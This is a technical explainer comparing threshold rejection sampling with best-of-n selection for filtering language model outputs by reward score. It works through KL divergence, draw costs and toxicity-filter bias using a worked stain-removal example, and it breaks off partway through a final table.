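# Threshold rejection sampling and best-of-n selection: two ways to filter a language model's outputs with a reward model

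## The two filters and the quantities used to compare them

A language model produces text by random sampling, so it can answer the same question well on one try and poorly on the next. Developers can reduce the role of chance by adding a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score, and using the scores to choose which reply the user sees. Threshold rejection sampling and best-of-n selection are the two simplest ways to do this. Both sample replies from the language model and discard some, without changing the model itself. The language model without any filtering is called the "base model".

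Threshold rejection, which some papers call "rewind-and-repeat", sets a bar in advance:

1. Fix a threshold score.
2. Draw one complete output from the base model and score it.
3. If the score is at or above the threshold, return the output. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 2.

Best-of-n sets a budget in advance:

1. Fix a number n.
2. Draw n complete outputs independently and score them all.
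3. Return the one with the highest score and discard the rest.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the base model has only four possible replies. Real models have vastly more, but using four makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The last two columns give each reply's probability under threshold rejection with a bar of 4 and under best-of-n with n = 2.

| Reply | Base probability | Score | Reward rank | Threshold at 4 | Best-of-2 |
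|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rub it hard with hot water | 0.20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Cover it with salt, then rinse | 0.30 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.21 |
| Blot it, then soak in cold water and detergent | 0.40 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| The same, with timings and a warning about the dryer | 0.10 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.19 |

With a bar of 4, a single draw passes with probability 0.8, which is the acceptance rate, w. Threshold rejection therefore usually stops after one draw, but it has no limit on the number of draws and continues for as long as it keeps drawing the hot-water reply. Best-of-2 always takes two draws, and whether it returns a given reply depends on the other draw. It returns the salt reply if the other draw is the hot-water reply, but not if it is the blotting reply. Threshold rejection returns the salt reply whenever it is the first draw to pass, even if the next draw would have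 scored much higher.

Threshold rejection has no limit on the number of draws, which is a practical problem. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a study of filters against toxic text, gives algorithms for both procedures, using a toxicity score instead of a reward, so lower is better. Its version of threshold rejection includes a tiny probability of accepting a failing output, because otherwise the loop might never end. Even with that probability set to one in a hundred million, some prompts could still need a hundred million generations on average. The study's toxicity tests therefore combine the two procedures, accepting the first output that passes and stopping after four draws regardless.

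Waiting time depends on whether the draws run in parallel as well as on how many there are. A server with spare capacity can generate all n outputs at once, whereas a threshold rule applied one draw at a time requires scoring each output before generating the next. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, accept that generating outputs one at a time is the best way to save generations, but find it far from the best when latency also counts.

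### Probabilities, scores and ranks

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses this setup. For example, an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 has probability 0.1. The token-by-token process hardly matters for filtering, so we can treat the base model as a probability distribution over complete outputs for a given prompt, like the second column of the table.

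The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number. Developers usually build it by taking a pretrained language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score, and training it on pairs of replies that people have compared. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference d between the first reply's score and the second's, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The blotting reply scores 6 and the salt reply 5, so the predicted preference for blotting is about 73%. Adding 100 to every score for this prompt would not change any of these predictions.

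So the absolute level of a score means very little. A threshold of 4 lets through 80% of outputs here, but on another prompt it might let through everything, or one output in a thousand. Jacobson and colleagues therefore replace each score with its position in the base model's own distribution of scores for that prompt. The reward rank used here is based on the same idea. It is the fraction of base-model outputs that score no higher than the given one. The salt reply has rank 0.5, because the base model produces a reply scoring 5 or less half the time. When ties are negligible, as they nearly are with a real-valued score over long texts, the rank of a base-model output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 on any prompt, so ranks can be compared across prompts even where scores can't.

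Best-of-n uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which output it selects. Threshold rejection sampling uses even less information, only which side of the threshold each score falls on, but someone has to choose a sensible threshold.

The win rate is the probability that a filtered output scores higher than a fresh output from the base model, with ties counting as half. Without a filter, the win rate is 0.5. In the shirt example, threshold rejection has a win rate of 0.60 and best-of-2 has 0.65. Because the reward model assigns the scores, the win rate doesn't measure aspects of quality that the reward model misses.

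### How far a filter moves the model

The density ratio of an output is its probability after filtering divided by its probability before. The probability of the detailed reply at the bottom of the table rises from 0.10 to 0.125 under the threshold, a ratio of 1.25, and to 0.19 under best-of-2, a ratio of 1.9. A ratio below 1 means the filter made the output less likely.

Entropy measures how spread out a whole distribution is. It equals −Σ p(y) ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability of output y and the sum runs over all outputs. A model with only one possible reply has entropy 0, and a model with four equally likely replies has entropy 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The base model in the table, whose probabilities are slightly uneven, has entropy 1.28 nats. Entropy is one of several measures of diversity, and it is crude because it counts two replies with the same content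 in different words as fully distinct.

To compare the distribution before filtering with the distribution after it, most of the literature uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Writing p for the base model and q for the filtered distribution,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) ).

It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs that the filter returns. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

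For a calculation by hand, lump the replies into two outcomes: the hot-water advice, which sets the stain, and everything else. The base model gives these 0.2 and 0.8. Best-of-2 returns the bad advice only when both draws are bad, so it gives 0.04 and 0.96. The divergence of the filtered distribution from the base model is

0.96 × ln(0.96/0.8) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.2) = 0.175 − 0.064 = 0.11 nats.

Swapping the roles of the two distributions gives a different answer:

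0.8 × ln(0.8/0.96) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.04) = −0.146 + 0.322 = 0.18 nats.

The two directions differ even more for threshold rejection, which gives the two outcomes probabilities of 0 and 1. The divergence is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, in the first direction. It is infinite in the second, because the base model sometimes produces an output that the filter never returns. The same is true of any filter that completely removes even one output, however rare, so the second direction is no use for judging how much a threshold changes the distribution. From here on, "KL divergence" means the divergence of the filtered distribution from the base model unless the text says otherwise.

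Lumping replies together also hides shifts in probability within a group. When the four replies are counted separately, the figure for best-of-2 rises from 0.11 to 0.17, because best-of-2 also moves probability among the three harmless replies. The threshold figure stays at 0.22, because threshold rejection doesn't change the proportions among those three.

The direction of KL also matters when developers train a model to imitate a filter. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ trained model), penalises the trained model for missing parts of the target. Reverse KL, KL(trained model ‖ target), penalises it for straying outside the target. Suppose the target is the threshold filter, and the trained model still gives the hot-water advice 4% of the time. Forward KL is then 0.04 nats, while reverse KL is infinite. If the target is instead best-of-2, which gives that advice 4% of the time, and the trained model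 never gives it, forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is 0.04 nats.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same vocabulary. In RLHF, developers train a language model to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes that penalty as reverse KL because the trained model comes first and the starting model second.

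### One name for several procedures

The original papers use "rejection sampling" to mean at least three different things. In statistics, where the term comes from, it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and randomly accepting or rejecting each draw, so that the accepted draws follow a target distribution that is harder to sample. Threshold rejection is rejection sampling in this sense, but best-of-n, as usually described, is not.

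Language-model researchers nevertheless began calling best-of-n "rejection sampling" early on. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering system with a web browser, uses the heading "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)" for a method that samples 4, 16 or 64 answers and keeps the one the reward model ranks highest, with no further training. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses the term in the same way, usually with 16 samples per reply. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) still defines rejection sampling as picking the highest-reward response out of n.

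A third usage adds a training step. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same name), Lambert uses "rejection sampling" to mean generating many completions, scoring them, and then fine-tuning the model on the top ones. He describes best-of-n as a "close relative" without the fine-tuning. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 2 chat models, WebGPT and the Anthropic assistant as users of the method, but WebGPT and Anthropic applied the selection when answering and did not fine-tune on the selected completions. The term is even less clear-cut when the score is a check for correctness. *BrowserAgent* (2025) describes "rejection sampling fine-tuning" in which the criterion may be a right answer or adherence to a constraint, which is closer to applying a threshold than to choosing the best of n.

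Papers use the name "rejection sampling" for different methods, so a claim about it in one paper may be false of the method in another. It is safest to check whether the procedure fixes the reward threshold or the number of samples, and whether any training follows.

### Rejection sampling in the statistician's sense

In statistics, rejection sampling draws samples from a target distribution q by using another distribution, p, that is easier to sample from. It requires a constant M such that q(y) is never more than M p(y). The method draws y from p, accepts it with probability q(y) / (M p(y)), and repeats until it accepts a draw. The accepted outputs follow q exactly.

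*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation methods, gives an example of rejection sampling that needs no reward model. To sample valid JSON, a strict data format, one draws strings from the language model and rejects every string that is not valid. The target is the base model restricted to valid strings, and the acceptance probability is always 1 or 0. Threshold rejection is the same procedure with "scores at least 4" as the condition instead of "valid".

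Other targets lead to softer rules. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, chose the target that solves the RLHF problem exactly: multiply each base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is a temperature, and rescale so that the total is 1. This is exponential tilting. The density ratio is largest for the highest-scoring output, so M has to equal the ratio there, and dividing by it leaves a simple acceptance probability,

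exp( (r − r_max) / β ),

with r_max the top score. In the shirt example with β = 2, the detailed reply always passes, the blotting reply passes 22% of the time, the salt reply 14% and the hot-water reply 2%. A hard threshold at 4 would have accepted the first three every time. The exponential rule therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which neither threshold rejection nor best-of-n uses, and it never quite rules anything out.

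The temperature β sets how much the filter relies on the reward model. With a very large β, the filter accepts everything and leaves the base model's output distribution unchanged. With a small β, it accepts almost only the top-scoring output. At β = 0.5, for example, the detailed reply makes up about 99% of accepted outputs. This is why Liu and colleagues treat the usual "keep the top few of N" procedure as a special case of their method.

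The equivalence holds for a finite batch. The highest score a language model could reach is unknown, so they estimated the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled replies and kept 8 of those for training. If r_max is taken from the batch, then as β approaches zero, the first reply accepted is the best of the 64. If r_max were the true maximum over all possible outputs, the first reply accepted would be the best output the model can produce, which might never be sampled. Xiong and colleagues say the main difficulty with the statistical method is its low acceptance rate, because the bound M can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

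This report uses statistical rejection sampling with an exponential target mainly as a point of comparison. The main question is whether threshold rejection sampling or best-of-n selection changes the model less for what it achieves. The shirt example shows why "what it achieves" needs a careful definition. Best-of-2 moves the model less than the threshold does (0.17 nats against 0.22) and has the higher win rate, but with best-of-2 one person in twenty-five gets the advice to rub the stain with hot water.

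## What threshold rejection does to the distribution

The threshold at 4 moves the model by 0.22 nats, which is the least that any filter can move it while completely removing the hot-water reply. The proof starts from the exact distribution that threshold rejection produces.

### The output distribution

Write p(y) for the base probability of an output y. For the filter to return an acceptable y on the third draw, the first two draws must fail, which has probability (1 − w)², and the third must be y, which has probability p(y). Adding up the same product for every possible number of draws gives the filtered probability,

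q(y) = p(y) × (1 + (1 − w) + (1 − w)² + …) = p(y) / w.

Outputs below the threshold get probability zero, so q is the base model's distribution conditional on passing. In the shirt example, w is 0.8, and dividing 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10 by 0.8 gives the 0.375, 0.50 and 0.125 in the table.

Threshold rejection divides the probability of every acceptable output by the same number, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sentences about where people first grew potatoes. If the base model is 100 times as likely to write "South America" as "Africa", and both sentences pass, the filtered model is still 100 times as likely to write "South America". The paper concludes that, among acceptable outputs, the filter doesn't distort the model's knowledge. A false sentence that passes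 the threshold also keeps its odds relative to the other acceptable outputs.

The guarantee covers individual outputs, not categories of output. Suppose a model writes short and long replies equally often, and 90% of the short ones pass but only 30% of the long ones. After filtering, three quarters of replies are short, even though the passing replies keep their order of probability. This matters later in the report, where the categories are texts about different groups of people.

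### Why no other complete filter moves the model less

Every output that the filter returns has the same density ratio, 1/w. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, so it is

KL(q ‖ p) = ln(1/w).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) state this formula for what they call rewind-and-repeat in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and credit Kim and colleagues with deriving it earlier.

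Now take any other distribution h that returns only acceptable outputs. On those outputs p(y) equals w q(y), so

KL(h ‖ p) = Σ h(y) ln( h(y) / (w q(y)) ) = KL(h ‖ q) + ln(1/w).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the KL divergence of h from p is at least ln(1/w), with equality only if h is q. Information theorists call q the information projection of p onto the set of distributions that satisfy the constraint, meaning the member of that set closest to p.

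The formula also gives the divergence added by any further preference. A filter that always gave the detailed reply about the shirt would be just as safe as the threshold, but its divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Of that, 0.22 comes from removing the hot-water advice and 2.08 from dropping two harmless replies.

The result applies only to filters that never return a failing output. Best-of-2 has a divergence below 0.22 nats because it sometimes returns a failing output. The result is about closeness to the base model, so it doesn't show which filter gains more reward for a given divergence.

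### What it costs in draws

Each draw passes independently with probability w, so the number of draws until one passes follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/w. This mean equals the density ratio, and the divergence is its logarithm, so making the filter strict enough to need ten times as many draws on average increases the divergence by about 2.3 nats.

| Acceptance rate | Mean draws | KL divergence (nats) | Draws that suffice 95% of the time |
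|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 2,995 |

The last column is about three times the mean when w is small, so anyone who budgets for the average will often run over. This kind of procedure is a Las Vegas algorithm, meaning that its answer is always exact but its running time is random. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses the term for a version that works one token at a time, which has the same trade-off. Rejection is much faster than checking the whole vocabulary when nearly all of the probability is on valid tokens, but plain rejection can be slower when very little is.

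### Reading the divergence off the number of draws

The formula ln(1/w) is no use to a developer who doesn't know w, and for a real prompt nobody does. Beirami and colleagues show that one run of the filter is enough for an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. If the filter stopped after M draws, the estimate is the harmonic number

H(M − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1),

with H(0) = 0. If the first draw passes, the estimate is 0 nats. If the fourth is the first to pass, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83 nats.

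This follows because the term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all fail, which happens with probability (1 − w)^k. The average estimate is therefore the sum of (1 − w)^k / k over all k, which is the standard power series for −ln w, or ln(1/w).

For w = 0.5, the true divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The filter stops after one, two, three or four draws with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the corresponding estimates are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.83. Multiplying each estimate by its probability and adding the results gives 0.55. Including runs of up to eight draws raises the total to 0.68, and the remaining terms bring it to 0.693. The more obvious estimate, ln M, is too low on average, at 0.51.

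The same estimator has an older use in statistics. In *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) used it to measure how well a simulation of human behaviour fits a participant's responses. They ran the simulator until it reproduced a response, then used the negative of this harmonic sum to convert the number of runs into an estimate of the response's log-probability. They credit the proof that the estimator is unbiased to a 1959 paper by de Groot. No other unbiased estimator with this stopping rule has a lower variance, and the variance never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however small w becomes.

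At w = 0.5, the estimate from a single run has a standard deviation of 0.76 nats, which is larger than the divergence being estimated. The estimator is useful for averages, because over 1,000 prompts with one run each, the standard deviation of the average estimate is at most 0.04 nats.

With a fixed number of draws, an unbiased estimate of ln w is impossible, because the average of anything computed from n pass-or-fail draws is a polynomial in w, and ln w isn't a polynomial. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain this with a slot machine. After 100 losing bets, a gambler knows that the chance of winning is low but can't tell 1% from 0.01%. The difference hardly affects whether to keep playing, but on a log scale it is 4.6 nats. So a developer who caps the loop to save time can no longer trust the harmonic estimate, and the error is worst on the prompts where an uncapped filter would have changed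 the model's output distribution the most.

### One threshold, many acceptance rates

So far we have treated w as a single number, but it depends on the prompt. If half of outputs pass the threshold on one prompt and one in a thousand pass on another, the filter needs 501 draws per reply on average, nearly all of them for the harder prompt, and the average divergence is 3.8 nats. Pooling equal numbers of draws from both prompts gives an acceptance rate of 25%, and using that rate for w would underestimate both averages, at about four draws per reply and 1.4 nats. Harder prompts would increase both averages without limit.

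If no output for a prompt can pass the threshold, the conditional distribution doesn't exist and the loop never ends. Kim and colleagues assume that at least one acceptable output exists. This assumption is mild, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but it only guarantees that the loop ends eventually.

Learned reward models make the problem worse because their scores tend to be higher for some prompts than for others. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, generated 960 replies to each of 100 prompts and found that the median score varied widely between prompts, even with the same language model and reward model. They concluded that a fixed reward threshold is inadequate.

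The alternative is to set the threshold at a quantile of each prompt's own scores, for example so that only the top 10% of outputs pass. Ties aside, w is then 0.1 on every prompt, so the filter takes ten draws on average and shifts the output distribution by 2.3 nats, whatever the scale of the scores. Limiting the shift in this way is also useful when the reward model is faulty.

A quantile threshold doesn't guarantee quality, though. If 95% of the replies to a question are dangerous, a filter that keeps the top 10% will keep some dangerous ones. If every reply is fine, the same filter throws away nine good replies for each one it keeps. So an absolute threshold makes sense when the score has a fixed meaning, such as a calibrated probability that a text is toxic. A quantile threshold suits scores that only rank replies to the same prompt, as the scores from most learned reward models do.

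The threshold can also be calculated from a penalty on each draw. Kalayci and colleagues use a classic result by the economist Martin Weitzman about a searcher who pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize found. If the boxes are all alike and never run out, the best policy is to stop at the first prize worth at least τ, where τ is the level at which the expected gain over τ from one more box equals the cost of opening it. That policy is threshold rejection. In the shirt example, a penalty of 0.1 points per draw sets τ at 8, so the best policy is to wait for the detailed reply. At 0.5 points per draw, τ falls to 5.6 and the blotting reply is accepted, and at 1 point per draw even the salt reply is accepted.

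Weitzman's rule requires knowing the distribution of scores, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate it during generation. After a minimum number of draws, their algorithm fits a curve to the upper half of the scores so far and estimates the 99th percentile for that prompt. It then values each reply by how close its score comes to that benchmark. In one variant, the user sets a target value, and drawing stops once the best reply so far reaches it. In tests with four language models and two reward models, the adaptive rule matched the average quality of fixed best-of-n with 15 to 35% fewer draws for all but the least demanding targets. The algorithm uses a threshold to decide when to stop, but its output doesn't exactly follow the conditional distribution because it returns the best reply it has seen rather than the latest.

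### A cap on the number of draws

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, an older DeepMind study, prevents endless resampling by capping the number of draws at K = 4. Its filter accepts the first continuation with a toxicity score below 0.01, and if all four fail, it returns the least toxic one.

Let f = (1 − w)^K be the probability that all K draws fail. With probability 1 − f at least one passes, and the first to pass follows the conditional distribution q. With probability f the filter falls back on the best of K failing outputs. Write b for the distribution of that fallback, which is best-of-K applied to the part of the base model below the bar. The capped filter is a mixture of the two:

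capped(y) = (1 − f) q(y) + f b(y).

The share of outputs that come from the fallback depends heavily on the prompt. It is 6% when half of draws pass, 66% when one in ten passes, and 96% when one in a hundred passes. The procedure is therefore nearly the same as threshold rejection on easy prompts and nearly the same as best-of-4 on the hardest ones. The mean number of draws is (1 − f)/w, which can't exceed K.

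The capped filter returns a failing output exactly as often as ordinary best-of-K, and when every draw fails, both return the same output. When at least one draw passes, best-of-K returns the highest-scoring one, while the capped filter returns the first that passes, which preserves the ratios between the probabilities of acceptable outputs. The capped filter therefore never moves the output distribution further from the model's than best-of-K does. In the shirt example, a threshold of 4 with a cap of two draws gives the four replies probabilities of 0.04, 0.36, 0.48 and 0.12. The hot-water advice is as frequent as under best-of-2, but the divergence is 0.11 nats instead of 0.17, and the filter takes 1.2 draws on average instead of two.

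Capping the number of draws at K also restores a limit on divergence that holds for every prompt. No output can become more than K times as likely as before, so the divergence is at most ln K, or 1.39 nats for K = 4. However, the cap removes the guarantee that every output passes the threshold.

The DeepMind researchers tested their filter on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, using 100,000 prompts from the web. They evaluated toxicity with Google's Perspective API, a different classifier from the one in the filter, so quirks of the filter's classifier alone couldn't produce a good result. For each prompt they generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens and checked whether at least one scored above 0.5 for toxicity. They also ran the model without a prompt.

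| Setting | Standard model | With the output filter |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Toxic prompts | 0.87 | 0.31 |

These figures are the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25, not the share of continuations that are toxic. If all toxic prompts were equally difficult, 0.31 would correspond to about 1.5% of continuations being toxic, and the standard model's 0.87 to about 8%. The filter does worst on toxic prompts, which is what we would expect from the mixture formula if few continuations pass there and the fallback is often used. But the two classifiers also disagree about some texts, and the results don't separate the two causes.

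Human raters found the filtered texts about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the standard model's. They also confirmed that the study's detoxification methods reduce toxicity. However, after strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. So when automatic scores are already very low, they are a poor guide to whether a further reduction would matter to a reader.

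### A test that a biased filter would pass

A toxicity classifier may flag harmless text about some groups of people as toxic, and a filter that relies on it will suppress that text. One test for this suppression measures loss per token, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of a document. If filtering makes the model worse at predicting text about a group, the loss on such text rises. The researchers proved that this test can barely detect suppression caused by threshold rejection.

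The proof concerns the study's uncapped loop, with ε as the tiny probability of accepting a failing output. Let c(y) be the probability of accepting y, which is 1 for passing outputs and ε for the rest. The same sum over draws as before gives

filtered(y) = p(y) c(y) / Z,

where Z is the average acceptance probability. Z is at most 1 and c(y) is at least ε, so the filtered probability of any document is at least ε p(y). Taking −ln of both sides and dividing by the document's length n, in tokens, shows that the loss per token rises by at most

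−ln(ε) / n.

If ε is one in a hundred million, the penalty −ln(ε) is 18.4 nats. It applies once per document, regardless of length, so it comes to 0.18 nats per token over 100 tokens and 0.02 over 1,000. The standard model's loss is about 2.4 nats per token.

The proof holds whatever the classifier flags. The researchers imagine one that flags every text mentioning an actress. The filter would then almost never let through a text about an actress, yet the loss on long articles about actresses would barely change. They conclude that a large rise in loss is evidence of bias, but a small rise doesn't rule it out.

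Average KL divergence can hide damage in a similar way. If texts about actresses make up 1% of what a model writes without a prompt, removing them all leaves w at 0.99 and gives a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. No other way of removing those texts would change the model less, but that doesn't justify removing them. The damage would show up on prompts that ask about an actress, where w would be close to zero, so it helps to check acceptance rates separately for each kind of prompt.

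The researchers measured the loss for output filters on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about four American ethnic groups. Best-of-4 raised the loss per token by at most 0.09 to 0.13 nats, depending on the group. Uncapped threshold rejection raised it by at most 0.21 to 0.30 nats with a threshold of 0.01, and by at most 0.05 nats with a threshold of 0.05. The increases are fairly even across groups, but the researchers' own argument implies that this is weak evidence of fairness.

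Their clearest evidence of harm to particular groups comes from a different intervention, removing toxic documents from the training data and training new models on the rest. The strictest version kept 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as a standard model a third of its size. Its loss rose more for text about women than about men, more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. Among the texts from this model that Perspective rated as toxic, 30% contained the word "gay", compared with 4% for the standard model. These findings don't measure what an output filter does to an unchanged model, but they show which groups a toxicity classifier is likely to treat unfairly. An output filter built on such a classifier could treat the same groups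 unfairly.

### Getting the same distribution with fewer draws

Later work has tried to keep the exact conditional distribution while wasting fewer draws. This is possible when it is clear from a partial output that the finished one will fail. For example, an invalid computer program often has an error in its first line, but plain rejection sampling generates the rest before discarding it.

Blocking invalid tokens as they come up is the quickest fix, but it changes the distribution. Suppose a model starts its output with A or B equally often, and that 1% of the continuations of A are valid but all continuations of B are. Among valid outputs, about 1% start with A. If the model blocks invalid tokens only when it reaches them, half of its outputs still start with A and must then end in one of the rare valid continuations, so outputs starting with A become about fifty times too common.

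*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method that learns from each draw. At every step of an output, the method records all the tokens that would have broken the rules. It then removes those continuations from future draws and lowers the probability of the earlier tokens that lead to them. Accepted outputs still follow the conditional distribution exactly, and the acceptance rate can only rise over time. In the paper's example, which uses a grammar for sums such as 1+0+1, the model draws the invalid 0++. An older adaptive method then rules out only outputs that begin with 0++, which removes 0.09 of probability from future draws. The new method also rules out the other invalid tokens recorded at each step, which removes 0.63.

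The gains were large when the researchers generated test inputs for software. In some cases the older method still rejected more than 99% of draws after 1,000 samples, while theirs rejected 70 to 95% after 100. The gains build up over many outputs for the same prompt, so they are much smaller for someone who needs a single reply.

Such methods help little when the reward model scores only complete replies. No beginning is certain to fail, and ruling out one complete text hardly helps when the model almost never writes the same long text twice. These filters still need an average of 1/w draws per accepted output as long as they sample from the base model, so Kim and colleagues first train a second model to produce acceptable outputs more often, then filter that model's outputs.

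## What best-of-n does to the distribution

Best-of-n multiplies each output's probability by a number that rises with its reward rank, while threshold rejection multiplies the probability of every acceptable output by the same number.

### The highest of n ranks

Without ties, the reward ranks of n draws are n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and best-of-n returns the draw with the largest. The largest is at most u only if all n are, which gives

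P(highest rank ≤ u) = u^n.

Differentiating gives the density at rank u,

n u^(n − 1).

The base model has density 1 at every rank, so this is also the density ratio. Under best-of-10, an output at the very top becomes 10 times as likely, one at rank 0.9 becomes 3.9 times as likely, and one at the median becomes 1/51 as likely. Outputs below rank 0.77, about three quarters of the base model's outputs, lose probability.

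The curve steepens quickly as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with n = 64, about half of what the filter returns comes from the top 1% of the base model's outputs.

In practice every output has some positive probability, so it covers a range of ranks. Imagine the outputs laid along a stick of length 1, from the lowest score to the highest, each taking up a length equal to its base probability. A draw from the base model is a random point on the stick, and best-of-n returns the output under the rightmost of n points. Write F for the right-hand end of an output's stretch, which is its reward rank, and F₋ for the left-hand end. Beirami and colleagues use this argument to show that best-of-n returns the output with probability

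F^n − F₋^n.

In the shirt example, the blotting reply covers the stretch from 0.5 to 0.9, so best-of-2 returns it with probability 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56. Larger values of n give:

| Reply | Base model | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.0000001 |
| Salt | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
| Blotting | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.594 | 0.348 |
| Detailed | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.344 | 0.651 |

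As n grows, the blotting reply, which is the second-best output, becomes more likely to be selected and then less likely. A few extra draws raise the chance that it appears, but with many draws the best output usually appears too and is selected instead.

Dividing F^n − F₋^n by the base probability, F − F₋, gives the density ratio as a sum of n terms:

F^(n−1) + F^(n−2) F₋ + … + F₋^(n−1).

No term is larger than 1, so the density ratio never exceeds n.

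Best-of-n makes the lowest-scoring outputs rare but never eliminates them. If the reward model ranks a fraction a of the base model's outputs below all the rest, best-of-n returns one of them with probability a^n. Reducing that probability to one in a million takes 9 draws if 20% of outputs are bad, 20 draws if half are, and 132 if 90% are. These figures hold only if the reward model ranks every bad output below every good one.

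If several outputs have the same score and the filter breaks ties at random, the formula gives the total probability of the tied outputs, which keep their base proportions relative to each other. If the score is only pass or fail, best-of-n therefore has the same output distribution as threshold rejection with a cap of n draws.

### Integrating to get the KL divergence

Without ties, averaging the logarithm of the density ratio over the returned outputs gives

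KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln( n u^(n−1) ) du.

The logarithm splits into ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The first part is a constant, and the density integrates to 1, so it contributes ln n. The second part requires the average of ln u under best-of-n:

∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln u du = [ u^n ln u − u^n / n ]₀¹ = −1/n.

Multiplying this average by n − 1 and adding ln n gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | ln n | KL divergence (nats) | Median rank of the returned output |
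|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 0.9993 |

For large n, the divergence is almost exactly one nat below ln n, so ten times as many draws add about 2.3 nats. Threshold rejection also adds about 2.3 nats when the average number of draws grows tenfold, but its divergence is higher for the same number of draws. A threshold that needs ten draws on average gives a divergence of 2.30 nats, compared with 1.40 for best-of-10.

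### How the formula came into use

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, gives the formula in a footnote without deriving it. The researchers used it to compare best-of-n with a model trained by reinforcement learning. At the same average reward, human labellers judged the two about equally good, but the trained model had moved further from its starting point. The researchers ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, which corresponds to 6.6 nats.

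OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 blog post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, explains why the divergence should be close to ln n. Best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution, and a filter that did exactly that would have a divergence of ln n. According to the post, the exact formula holds when the distribution has no point masses, that is, when no single output has positive probability. A language model never meets this condition, because it gives every output it can produce some positive probability. The formula can still be a good approximation if all those probabilities are tiny.

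The formula is convenient because it depends only on n, not on the base model, the prompt or the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it to calculate the horizontal axis of their best-of-n graphs, which show how true quality changes as selection becomes stronger. They fitted curves to results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and tested the predictions up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Other papers also treated the formula as exact.

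### The formula is an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the probability of returning the better output rises from 1/2 towards 1. Since that probability can at most double, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit.

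The shirt example behaves the same way. Its ceiling is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, because the base model gives the detailed reply with probability 0.1.

| n | Formula | True value, two equal outputs | True value, shirt example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
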